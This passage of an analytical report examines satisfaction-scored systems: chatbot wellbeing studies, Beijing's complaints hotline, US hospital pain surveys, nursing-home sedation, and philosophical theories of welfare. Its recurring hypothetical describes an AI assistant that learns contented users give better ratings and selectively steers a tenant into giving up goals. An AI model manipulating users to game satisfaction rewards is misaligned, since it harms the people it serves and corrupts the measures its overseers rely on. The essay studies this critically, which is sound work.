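These effects are small and uncertain. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the size of the first loneliness result. Participants knew which group they were in, and keeping a two-week commitment might itself make people feel more competent. More people also dropped out of the control group, where 74.3% completed the final survey, compared with 85.9% of the fourteen-day group. The true effect is larger than the estimate if the people who left the control group were especially lonely, and smaller if they were especially sociable. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the uneven drop-out, but no adjustment can fully account for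 missing answers.

### Claude users over six months

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) followed users for longer but didn't change how they used AI, so it can show only correlations. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. It also matched their answers with usage records.

Wellbeing was barely related to how much people used Claude.ai and more closely related to how deliberately they used it. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research, reports that the strongest correlation, 0.36, was between deliberate use and how well people felt they understood themselves. Deliberate use therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-understanding. It might improve self-understanding, but people who understand themselves well may instead be better at deciding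 when to use a chatbot.

Over the six months, life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships hardly changed. People's sense of their own capability fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12. Among 18- to 24-year-olds it fell by 0.27, three times as much.

凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that the decline in how capable people felt was unrelated to how much they used Claude, and that those who increased their use felt slightly more capable. These usage records don't support the obvious explanation that Claude was doing people's thinking for them. People might feel less capable because the job market is difficult, or because they compare themselves with AI systems that keep improving. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a group of similar people who didn't use AI.

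The interviews contain clearer evidence about skills, though people were judging their own. In interviews about skills, 80% of people said they had improved a skill or learned a new one. But 25% of 18- to 24-year-olds said AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Line-by-line coding and independent thinking were among the most commonly mentioned losses. 虎嗅网 reports that 69% of the new skills depended on AI. Someone who can build a website only with Claude has a new option, but may lose it if the price rises or the company closes their account.

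### Companions for lonely people

Companion chatbots are designed to act as friends, partners or confidants, so how they make users feel is central to what they offer. There is evidence of short-term benefit. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies suggesting that companions can reduce loneliness, provide emotional support and help people feel heard.

Whether the benefit lasts is less clear. Sharma and colleagues report that two randomised trials of sustained AI interaction, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. A trial may miss benefits for the loneliest people if most of its participants weren't lonely at the start.

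Surveys of people who chose to use companions have more mixed results. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Overall, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing, but people who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively. Among those seeking companionship, people who disclosed more about themselves reported lower wellbeing. Unhappy people have more reason to look for company and more to confide, so these findings don't show that companions made anyone unhappy.

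Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had used them for companionship at the start. Their use was also associated with less time spent with other people, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing.

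The researchers estimated this indirect link through human contact by multiplying its two parts. People one standard deviation higher on chatbot intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each extra standard deviation of in-person time was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. The product is about −0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny.

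The link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing may not be causal. Zhang and colleagues accounted for people's wellbeing at the start, but they measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. A person whose friends had moved away could have turned to a chatbot because they were already unhappy. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, and some of them may have recovered and lost interest. The abstention experiment makes the idea that chatbots displace human contact more plausible, but its participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks.

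Public agencies also pay for companions such as ElliQ, a talking tabletop device that a publicly funded programme in New York gives to older people. The programme reports lower loneliness scores. For someone who can rarely leave home, the alternative may be no company at all, so a fall in loneliness could be a real improvement. But the score would fall whether the device helped someone arrange visits or made them stop wanting any. A lower score could also give a council a reason to pay for fewer visits. Counting visits, calls and outings would help distinguish these cases, as long as the agency kept offering them.

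### Good at comfort, poor at teaching

Other studies measure whether chatbots behave in ways likely to help or harm people, rather than measuring the people themselves. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models on 809 kinds of behaviour. Guiding a student towards their own solution, for example, counts as desirable. The study simulated six conversations for each model and behaviour, 48,540 in total, and a language model judged whether each behaviour occurred.

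The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided undesirable ones in 53.1%. They scored lowest on learning and skill development, where they did what the experts wanted in 45.9% of tests and avoided what the experts didn't want in only 16.3%. Supporting users' agency was also a common weakness, while emotional support was a common strength.

The scores don't show that training on satisfaction ratings caused chatbots to comfort people well but teach them poorly, though one might expect it to have that effect. People who ask for a finished letter usually want one, and a chatbot that insisted on teaching them to write it would be tiresome. The simulated users also couldn't learn or forget anything, so the benchmark can't show whether real people lose skills.

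Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, so individual scores may be wrong fairly often. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found a gap of 38.6 percentage points between the best and worst models at avoiding undesirable behaviour, but only 15.9 points for desirable behaviour. The large gap in undesirable behaviour suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce it.

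### Which signs of pacification the studies measured

The table compares what each study measured with the three signs of pacification.

| Evidence | More content? | Fewer options, less skill or less effort? | Would people reject the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | User ratings and preferences | Not measured | Not measured |
| Claude conversations | Thumbs-up ratings | Partly, when users handed over decisions | Partly, through expressions of regret |
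| Two weeks without AI | Mood, wellbeing and loneliness | Contact with people, and feelings of competence and autonomy | Partly, through later AI use |
| Six months of Claude use | Life satisfaction | People's own reports of capability and skills | Not measured |
| Character.AI follow-up | Wellbeing | Time with people | Not measured |
| ImpactBench | Not measured | Chatbot behaviour only | Not measured |

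No study found all three signs in the same people. In the abstention experiment, people who kept using AI were lonelier and no happier than those who stopped, so they did not gain contentment in return for what they lost. Claude users felt slightly less capable, while their life satisfaction stayed the same. Both results suggest that people may lose something without their mood changing, and a satisfaction target would not prevent that.

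The last column is the hardest to fill in, because it requires people to judge their use of AI after time away from it. Zhao and colleagues came closest, though they were mainly interested in loneliness. Two weeks after the longer break ended, people who had taken it reported spending less time on AI than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. Some of them may have preferred life with less AI once they had tried it. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups showed no clear difference in actual use.

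## Public services and hospitals scored by satisfaction

Governments and hospitals can change people's circumstances, so their satisfaction scores have a better chance than a chatbot's of rising because people are better off. A chatbot can soothe a tenant about a damp wall, for example, but can't send a builder. The pressure to raise scores is also different in public services, where it falls mainly on officials, doctors and care staff whose careers or budgets depend on the scores.

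### A complaint in Beijing

Since January 2019, Beijing has judged local officials partly by how they deal with calls to 12345, the city's complaints and enquiries hotline. The hotline handled 24.195 million requests in 2024, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025).

In *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing’s digital citizen request system*, Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer followed one request through the system. A man they call Mr Wang phoned to report rubbish dumped at a factory gate.

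1. **Complaint.** An operator logged the call and picked one of 2,245 categories, and the software displayed the relevant regulations.
2. **Dispatch.** The request went to the district and then to the town, whose staff confirmed receipt within ten minutes. In other cases the software chooses the office itself.
3. **Deadline.** Officials have two hours for emergencies, 24 hours for water, power, gas and heating, and seven days for most other problems. Complicated cases can take up to 30 days.
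4. **Repair.** Local staff cleared the rubbish the next day. An official then phoned Mr Wang and filed the recording as proof. He said he was satisfied 96 seconds into the call and very satisfied five seconds later.
5. **Follow-up call.** The hotline rang him again to ask whether anyone had contacted him, whether they had solved the problem and how satisfied he was.

The city uses such records to calculate response, resolution and satisfaction rates, and ranks its 343 streets and towns by them. Each month the city's party secretary names the ten best and the ten worst. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) reports that the "honor lists" and "shame rolls" appear on internal platforms, so officials are humiliated mostly in front of colleagues. Even so, one street leader with a low rank had to explain himself in six interviews with district officials within a week.

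Officials told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that most areas' satisfaction rates differ by only a few decimal points. One township official said the township handles about 600 cases a month. At that volume, each dissatisfied caller lowers the satisfaction rate by 0.17 percentage points, which could move the township down many places in the ranking.

### Repairs and closed files

According to official figures, the resolution rate rose from 53% to 97% over six years and the satisfaction rate from 65% to 97.3%. The figures come from *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024), a report from the Beijing Forum on SRPC, the city's own conference on the reform.

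If the two rates cover the same callers, at least 12 in every 100 were satisfied at the start even though nobody had solved their problem. In 2024 the rates were 96.7% and 97%, so the gap had almost closed. The improvement seems to have come from solving problems rather than soothing callers. But officials ask about both satisfaction and resolution in the same follow-up call, and a caller whom an official has persuaded may give the answer the official wants to both questions.

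Li and colleagues offer better evidence that problems were actually fixed. They interviewed 42 officials and hotline staff and spent more than 60 hours watching the system at work. In 2017 a resident called repeatedly about a blocked storm drain, and nobody came for two weeks, until her complaint spread on social media. In 2020 a team reached a sewage leak within an hour of being assigned to it and had the pipe replaced within half a day. By the end of 2022, the average time to resolve a complaint had fallen from over 20 days to under 5. Among complaints that needed several agencies, the share those agencies resolved jointly rose from 42% in 2017 to 78%.

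They explain that this happened because the software now assigns a complaint to several offices at once, and a delay by one lowers the scores of all. Before the reform, an office was safest proving that a problem belonged to someone else. At one meeting, the researchers watched a street office director show the live scores on a screen to the district's leaders and tell a bureau chief that a late inspection report was lowering both their scores. Satisfaction was a useful target here because it gave a junior official some power over a senior one.

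Caution is warranted because the city supplied the figures, the researchers had insider access, and time to resolution measures how quickly officials close a file. Someone facing a seven-day deadline may patch a pipe that needs replacing. Li and colleagues expect such quick fixes based on economic theory and studies of other Chinese reforms, but they did not count cases in Beijing. The city could test this prediction by checking how often it receives repeat complaints about the same problem at the same address within a year.

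Some of the city's work does deal with the causes of complaints. Since 2021 it has used its complaint records to choose common problems, such as broken street lamps, for citywide repair. One district sent inspectors to look for troublesome air-conditioner drains in June to reduce calls in July. In the toy model of a wellbeing score, fixing a drain before anyone has to complain counts as a rise in circumstances.

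The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) defends the system, arguing that it stops officials from producing documents and managing appearances instead of solving problems. This seems largely right for potholes and rubbish, because the official can see the problem and fix it, and the caller can tell whether it has been fixed.

### When officials can't fix the problem

In autumn 2022, callers flooded the hotline with complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care. Li and colleagues report that street-level officials couldn't resolve them all. Local offices couldn't end a lockdown, though they could deliver food or answer politely.

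The city had already changed how it scored such calls. In 2021 a hotline employee told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that response speed made up 40% of the score for pandemic requests, compared with 20% for ordinary ones, and that satisfaction counted for only 20%. An official could therefore earn a good part of the score by promptly answering someone they couldn't help. Beijing's leaders decided which failures counted by setting the weights for everyone below them, and they had no satisfaction rate of their own.

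Ordinary problems can also be beyond a local office's power to fix. *莫让“满意率”成基层考核紧箍咒* (柳, 2024), a newspaper commentary, describes townships in western China that receive complaints about ageing sewers and have no money to replace them, but still have to raise their satisfaction rate. Nearly 80% of townships in one monthly ranking got full marks, so a single unhappy caller could put a township near the bottom even if more than 90% of its callers were satisfied. Leaders of the bottom three townships have to account for themselves.

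柳 argues that officials in this position end up fobbing people off and asking them to say they are satisfied, and warns that some may fake the data. This opinion piece draws on interviews with officials but doesn't document a caller who gave in to pressure. There is little direct, independent evidence of such pressure, though officials do have the opportunity to apply it. In Mr Wang's case, the town had his surname and phone number and called him before the hotline did. When a complaint accuses local officials, the hotline can withhold the caller's details from the district because of the risk of retaliation.

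In *Mechanical Responsiveness*, Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025) examined 861 online petitions from one district of a large, unnamed Chinese city. Officials completed 91% of cases in a year, but resolved only 32.4% of the environmental complaints. One official explained that completing a case usually means telling the petitioner the outcome. When residents asked the government to remove chemical plants that gave off toxic gas, officials replied about a suspended housing project and thanked them for their understanding.

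Hu and colleagues call this "mechanical responsiveness," in which officials produce fast, complete records to satisfy their superiors, whether or not the petitioner gets anything. This responsiveness isn't always soothing, either. One new employee helped to settle a dispute over unpaid wages, but a worker who wanted his money sooner complained about her attitude, and her managers reprimanded her. She concluded that she should be "cold and neutral" with petitioners to avoid complaints.

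### Whether people stop complaining

Hu and colleagues warn that if officials keep responding in this way, citizens will lose faith in the system and disengage from politics. That would be close to pacification, except that people who have lost faith aren't content. But the researchers did not measure political engagement, and what they did find points the other way. After the district introduced a new complaints app, more people bypassed local officials and took their petitions to higher authorities.

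*Engagement without Resolution* (He, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from interviews with more than 60 officials in another eastern city. Grassroots offices there have to answer for complaints that only higher departments can settle. When an office asks for help, the department may send a junior employee who takes a photograph and leaves. The local officials then try to placate people with care and kindness, which takes too much time to do for everyone. Many complainants respond by raising their demands and going to a higher level of government, some as far as Beijing. However, the officials had reason to exaggerate their difficulties, and nobody interviewed a sample of people who had given up.

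Beijing's hotline received 12.9% more requests in 2024 than in 2023, so users overall had not stopped calling. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues note that solving one resident's problem encourages others to call, so more calls don't necessarily mean worse services.

Fewer calls would be just as hard to interpret. In an interview by 郑 (2026), a Tsinghua University professor treats slower growth or a decline in calls in many cities as a sign of rising quality, partly because people now settle simple matters online. A decline could also mean that people have stopped expecting an answer. Beijing's officials have a reason to want fewer calls, whatever the cause, because a daily report lists the ten areas with the most requests. After one township appeared in the top ten, its party secretary had to attend meetings with three supervisory bodies. A complaint rate can therefore be a useful check on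 a satisfaction score only if nobody gains by lowering it.

The central government has acknowledged part of the problem. In June 2025, the General Office of China's State Council told local governments not to set unrealistic hotline targets, chase rankings for their own sake, or pass specialised departments' work to grassroots offices (国务院办公厅, 2025). The last instruction may matter more than the others, because officials who have the power to fix a problem have less need to beg for good ratings.

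### Scoring the caller's mood

Some governments have recorded people's emotions as well as their answers. In 2017, staff at the hotline in Yinchuan, a city in north-western China, noted how each caller sounded. Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Records, Analyzes Citizens’ Emotions* gives the totals for just over three months: 81,124 callers were "mild", 5,864 "gloomy", 4,885 "irritated" and 541 "out of control". About 88% of callers were mild, which a supervisor took as a sign that residents were satisfied with the hotline.

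This is a poor inference, because someone can complain calmly out of politeness, because they only want information, or because they no longer expect much. A tenant who rages about damp in January and mentions it wearily in June would move from "irritated" to "mild", even if the damp were no better. The call centre mostly wanted to give more attention to angry callers, which is sensible if they are in more urgent trouble, but it would also teach people that shouting works. Here people did the scoring and used it to sort complaints. As a target for staff, the score would be worse than a satisfaction rate, because it isn't based on asking callers what they think.

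Ratings at service counters can also cluster at the top of the scale. 厦门市数据管理局's *厦门市政务服务“好差评”情况通报* (2025) covers about 1.06 million ratings of government services in the city of Xiamen in the first quarter of 2025. Of these, 99.94% were "very satisfied", 370 were "satisfied" and 75 were "basically satisfied". The services may well be good, but these figures can't help a manager tell a good office from an excellent one. At the main service centre, 97.61% of customers gave an electronic rating on the spot, possibly within sight of the clerk who served them. Customers who expect to need that clerk again have little reason to give less than the top rating.

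### Pain questions in American hospitals

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, surveys patients after they leave hospital. In October 2012 it began linking part of hospitals' payments to the answers. Two questions asked how often staff had controlled the patient's pain and how often they had done everything they could to help with it. Opioids relieve pain quickly but can cause addiction, so many doctors feared that the survey rewarded overprescribing.

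Medicare tied little hospital money directly to patients' answers about pain. By 2017 it was holding back 2% of its basic hospital payments and returning the money according to performance. The patient survey made up a quarter of the performance score, and pain was one of the survey's eight topics. Pain scores therefore affected roughly 2% × 25% × 1/8 = 0.06% of payments, or about $60,000 for a hospital that received $100 million. The pressure on an individual doctor could be much greater, since some hospitals also used survey results to set doctors' pay.

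Two studies support the doctors' fear. Aleksandra Zgierska and colleagues surveyed 155 doctors in 2014 for *Impact of patient satisfaction ratings on physicians and clinical care*. Nearly half believed that pressure for better ratings led to inappropriate care, including unnecessary opioids and antibiotics. In a 2018 study of visits to a Californian family clinic, Anthony Jerant and colleagues found that patients whose doctor refused a request for pain medication rated the doctor about 11 percentile points lower than patients whose doctor agreed.

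But opioids don't seem to have raised the scores much. In 2014, Tayler Schwartz and colleagues found no link between the satisfaction ratings of 4,749 emergency patients and whether they had received painkillers, including opioids. In 2017, Jay Lee and colleagues found that, among 47 Michigan hospitals, those that prescribed more opioids after surgery did not get better scores on the pain questions.

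These findings are compatible. The later studies show that prescribing opioids was a poor way to improve a score, but some doctors may still have tried it. People can act on what they believe an incentive rewards, and a doctor remembers the patient who was angry about not getting a prescription. An algorithm trained on the same survey might have dropped the tactic once it didn't raise scores, or found a subtler way to raise them.

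Medicare announced in 2016 that it would stop using the pain questions to set payments. It said it knew of no study linking them to opioid prescribing, but it wanted to remove any perceived pressure to prescribe. It then replaced them with questions about how well staff talked to patients about pain, and dropped those too in October 2019. This removed the incentive but left the survey with no question that would reveal a hospital neglecting pain. Asking patients what they were able to do a month later, as health researchers do with capability questionnaires, might have avoided both problems.

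### Satisfied patients and death rates

*The Cost of Satisfaction*, a 2012 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues, used a national survey of about 52,000 American adults and tracked deaths among more than 36,000 of them for an average of almost four years. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter, were more likely to be admitted to hospital and had a 26% higher death rate.

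Doctors who give patients whatever they ask for might produce this pattern, since unnecessary drugs and operations carry risks. Illness could also produce it, because sick people see their doctors more often, may come to value them more, and are more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health and chronic diseases, and the link became stronger when they left out the sickest patients. This counts against illness as the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a household survey can't capture everything a doctor knows about how ill someone is.

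By contrast, a 2010 study by Seth Glickman and colleagues of 6,467 heart attack patients at 25 American hospitals found fewer deaths at hospitals with more satisfied patients, even after accounting for how well the hospitals followed treatment guidelines. In *The Patient Experience and Health Outcomes* (2013), Matthew Manary and colleagues criticised Fenton's study for linking a general opinion of a year's care to deaths that often came much later. They argued that surveys are more informative when they ask about a particular stay soon after it ends, and about specifics such as whether nurses explained the treatment.

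The heart attack study seems more relevant to hospitals, and Fenton's to long-term care, where patients have more chances to ask for things. Neither study shows what happens when satisfaction becomes a target. Fenton's patients answered a government survey, and their doctors earned nothing from the answers.

### Sedation in nursing homes

Some nursing homes have used antipsychotic drugs to pacify residents with dementia who shout, wander or resist care. The drugs can help when someone is in severe distress or a danger to others, but they also sedate people. The US Food and Drug Administration warned in 2005 that they increase the risk of death in older people with dementia, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 in trials that mostly lasted about ten weeks.

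A sedated resident makes fewer demands on an understaffed nursing home. Visiting relatives may see someone calm, and families' satisfaction scores might improve. Residents with severe dementia often can't answer a survey. The agency that runs Medicare therefore chose a different indicator in 2012, the share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics, and later used it in homes' public star ratings. The official figure fell from 23.9% at the end of 2011 to below 15% by 2021.

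The indicator left out residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, because antipsychotics can be appropriate treatment for those conditions. A home could therefore lower its rate without taking anyone off the drugs. Suppose 20 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics. If a doctor records schizophrenia for ten of those 20, the home reports 10 residents out of 90, and its rate drops from 20% to 11%.

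In 2021 the inspector general of the US health department reported that nearly a third of the residents nursing homes had recorded as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claims for treating it. Missing claims don't prove that a diagnosis was false, but schizophrenia rarely begins in old age. The same year, Katie Thomas and colleagues at the *New York Times* calculated that at least 21% of residents were on antipsychotics, counting those the indicator left out.

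Homes also switched drugs. In *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022), the inspector general found that antipsychotic use had fallen but that use of anticonvulsants, some of which also sedate, had risen. The share of long-stay residents who received any psychotropic drug stayed at about 80% from 2011 to 2019. The agency that runs Medicare began auditing schizophrenia diagnoses in 2023 and can lower a home's star rating if the records don't support them.

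Sedating someone for the convenience of staff takes away abilities, and most people would surely reject it in advance. But it doesn't fully meet the definition of pacification, because a drugged person is quiet but not necessarily content. Observers can easily miss that difference when they judge someone's wellbeing from the outside, as the Yinchuan supervisor did from the sound of a voice. The false diagnoses also show that replacing a satisfaction score with an objective count isn't enough, because the people who wanted a better number still controlled the records behind it.

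### From officials to software

In all these cases, the people trying to raise the scores were local officials, doctors and care staff. Software has mostly moved information around, although its role in hotlines is growing fast. Since early 2025, Chinese cities have been adding the language model DeepSeek to their hotlines, according to Soon Kueh's *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*. In Liaoning province, DeepSeek cut the time to send a complaint to the right office from ten minutes to a few seconds. But a study of 36 major cities found AI services on the hotline websites of only 14.

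In Beijing, software transcribes calls and suggests answers to operators. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Super Intelligent* (2024) adds that the hotline began testing a robot that makes the follow-up calls and collects all three rates. The State Council's General Office has since encouraged other places to explore automated follow-up. A robot could make the scores more accurate because it asks everyone the same question in the same tone, whereas a human caller might skew the results to protect colleagues.

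It would also record what callers wanted, what the city told them and the rating they gave afterwards, for a large share of 24 million requests a year. Those records are the data needed to train an assistant on satisfaction. No government is publicly known to have trained an AI directly on its population's satisfaction or wellbeing.

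## What theories of welfare say about a contented but limited life

Anyone training an AI to raise a population's wellbeing would have to decide what wellbeing is. Philosophers use the word for how well a life goes for the person living it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their accounts into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Life satisfaction and capabilities need separate treatment because surveys rely on life satisfaction and many critics of surveys prefer capabilities.

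When the assistant arrived, the tenant with the damp wall rated life at 6, was waiting for a transfer and planned to train as a nurse. Five years later, the tenant rates it at 8, likes their evenings and neighbours, and no longer wants the transfer or the training. Both are also now out of reach, because the transfer list has closed to new applicants and the tenant has forgotten the maths that the nursing course requires. A description of this life would have horrified the tenant at the start. The assistant never lied, but it had learned that contented tenants give better ratings, and over hundreds of conversations it chose which true things to mention.

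### Hedonism and the experience machine

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham, who made this the basis of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. The tenant now has more pleasant days, so a hedonist must conclude that the assistant did the tenant good. To a hedonist, the wall and the lost training matter only through their effect on how the tenant feels.

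Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) gives the best-known argument against this view. He imagines a machine that provides any experience its user wants. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, convinced that they are writing a great novel or making a friend, and comes out every two years to choose the next two years of experiences. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. We want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. The machine also limits us to a world that other people made up. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) asks readers to imagine that they are the last person alive, so that duties to others can't explain the refusal.

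Nozick made the same point in 1989 without the experience machine. He argued that few parents would wish their child a happy life in which the child's friends, spouse and admirers were all secretly pretending.

The tenant's case is harder than either of these, because the evenings and the neighbours are real. Nozick's first reason still applies, since the tenant wanted to nurse people and never will. Nozick also imagines a "result machine", which brings about in the world whatever its user would have brought about, and he finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. An assistant that handles everything well is closer to the result machine than to the tank.

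Hedonists can reasonably reply that people who care about real achievements for their own sake usually enjoy life more than people who chase pleasure directly, so we would expect the first group to recoil from the experience machine even if hedonism were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it methodologically unsound to dismiss hedonism after a quick look at the machine. Some of the reluctance may also come from attachment to the life people already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their life outside, close to half wanted to stay in.

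John Stuart Mill tried to improve on Bentham by ranking some kinds of pleasure above others, relying on the judgment of people who had experienced both kinds. Pacification undermines that test because the tenant no longer remembers being good at something difficult.

A system built to maximise pleasure wouldn't necessarily sedate people, since absorbing projects are among the best sources of pleasure. But it would have no reason to favour a nursing course over an easy hobby that never disappoints, or to keep the transfer list open for someone who has stopped thinking about it.

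### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

On a life satisfaction theory, a life goes well when the person living it is satisfied with it by their own standards. The tenant has gained two points, worth £26,000 a year at the Treasury's rate.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner defends a more careful version in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). Satisfaction counts as welfare only if it is informed and autonomous. It is informed if learning the truth about one's circumstances wouldn't change it, and autonomous if it doesn't rest on values instilled by manipulation or conditioning. To apply the first requirement, someone could tell the tenant what the law requires of landlords, what similar tenants have achieved and how the assistant earned its ratings. If the tenant's 8 then fell to a 5, the 8 was not a fair measure of how well their life was going.

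If the tenant's rating stayed at 8, the answer would depend on autonomy, which is much harder to establish. Everyone gets their values from somewhere, so a strict enough test of autonomy would rule out even the values people get from an ordinary upbringing. Sumner accepts what people say about their own lives unless there is a particular reason for doubt. There seems to be a strong enough reason here, because the assistant gained from the tenant's contentment and spent five years producing it.

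An optimiser built on Sumner's theory could target the ratings people give after such a briefing. It might learn to raise them by improving people's lives, or by making people so settled in their views that no briefing could change their minds. Both methods would produce the same ratings, so an auditor would have to read the earlier conversations to tell which one the optimiser had used.

### Desires, satisfied or removed

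Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whatever they feel or believe about it. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference that *p* as satisfied if and only if *p* is true. Someone in Nozick's tank who wants to write a novel therefore doesn't get what they want. The tenant wants quiet evenings and has them, so their preference is satisfied.

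Philosophers have refined the theory in response to awkward cases, most of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes through.

| Which desires count | Awkward case | The tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has now | A furious teenager wants to harm himself to spite his mother | Doing well |
| All desires over a lifetime, added up | A drug gives no pleasure but creates a craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies | Doing well, if the assistant created enough wants that it could satisfy |
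| Mainly desires about one's life as a whole | A monk raised in a monastery stays because he can't picture any other life | Depends on whether the old plan or the new one counts |
| Those the person would have if fully informed | A brilliant mathematician, fully informed, wants only to count blades of grass | Could do better, if information revived the wish to study |

On the version in the last row, a person must have a desire before satisfying it does them any good. Enrolling the tenant on a nursing course would not help unless they came to want it again.

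Judging a life by a person's desires can also give the opposite result from judging it by their feelings. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, shows this with a person who always ranks two bundles of goods the same way, although the enjoyment they get from both changes. Suppose that in the first year the tenant would get 6 units of enjoyment from a life with the transfer and the training open to them, and 4 from a life without them. By the fifth year the assistant has raised these figures to 9 and 8. The tenant had the wider life in the first year and has the narrower one in the fifth, so their enjoyment has risen from 6 to 8. But they would choose the wider life in both years, so by their preferences they are worse off. If the assistant had instead raised the figures to 7 and 8, the tenant would prefer the narrower life by the fifth year, and their ranking would depend on the year in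 which they were asked.

People may stop wanting what they can't have, a reversal that the social theorist Jon Elster made famous with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) calls the fox's new preference adaptive. He asks why we should judge options by people's wants if a lack of options produced those wants. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, a utilitarian who counts only wants must say that he loses nothing when somebody else takes them.

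In a preface to the book, the philosopher Richard Holton identifies two objections to such a utilitarian. One is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes. The other is that if people adapt completely, every policy satisfies them, so the theory no longer gives any guidance. The second objection has a practical consequence for an optimiser. If repairing the wall and persuading the tenant to accept it as it is would both end in full satisfaction, the optimiser will choose whichever is cheaper.

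The philosopher Christoph Fehige accepts something close to the conclusion that troubles Elster. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as having no preference, other things being equal. He calls this view antifrustrationism, because it holds that all that matters about preferences is avoiding frustrated ones. Suppose the tenant has ten equally strong desires, four of them satisfied. If we add a point for each satisfied desire and subtract one for each frustrated desire, the total is −2. Fehige would only subtract points for the frustrated desires, which makes the total −6.

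| What the assistant does | Satisfied | Frustrated | Adding up | Fehige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | −2 | −6 |
| Fulfils the other six desires | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Talks the tenant out of the six | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Creates twenty new desires that are easy to satisfy | 24 | 6 | 18 | −6 |

An optimiser that maximises the sum of fulfilled desires would do best by creating cravings and satisfying them, as the drug does. Fehige's view removes that incentive, which is an advantage, but it also implies that talking the tenant out of six desires is as good as fulfilling them.

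A defender of Fehige could reply that old desires count permanently, so the tenant's wish to become a nurse stays frustrated even after the tenant is persuaded to give it up. This protects the tenant but not the tenant's children, who might grow up with the assistant and never want to move or study. An optimiser built on this version would try to influence people before their wishes had formed. Fehige's view also seems to imply that an empty world is better than one full of happy people with a single frustrated wish between them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* lists eight critiques of the view.

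### Goods on a list

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Some of these theorists, called perfectionists, explain the list by appeal to human nature. In their view, if acquiring knowledge is part of being human, then knowledge makes a life better.

Under an objective list theory, how well the tenant is doing depends on which goods are on the list. If the list includes achievement and autonomy, the tenant has lost a good deal, and the extra contentment may not make up for it. If it includes only friendship and pleasure, the tenant is doing well.

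Critics call these theories elitist, because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither likes it nor wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that counts the goods on the list only when the person enjoys or wants them. This weakens the case against the assistant, because once the assistant has ended the tenant's interest in nursing, the training would no longer be good for the tenant and losing it would do them no harm. A defender of these theories might do better to accept the charge of elitism and argue that an elitist theory can still be true.

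They can add that a theory about what is good for people gives nobody permission to impose it. A person could think the tenant's life impoverished and still believe that everyone should leave the tenant alone. That separation is harder to keep in an optimiser than in philosophy, because an optimiser pursues whatever definition its designers give it. A system that scored knowledge and achievement might keep pressing the tenant to finish a course they hated. Adding autonomy to the list would help, but the system could still sacrifice it for large enough gains in the other goods.

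### Capabilities

Sen asks whether someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill can be doing well just because religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made them satisfied with their lot. He agrees that happiness is valuable but thinks other things are too. He also points out that people can be happy without something and still value it. So when the city asks whether the tenant is satisfied with the flat, it could easily also ask whether a dry one would be better. If an assistant had changed only the tenant's mood, the answer to that second question would stay the same.

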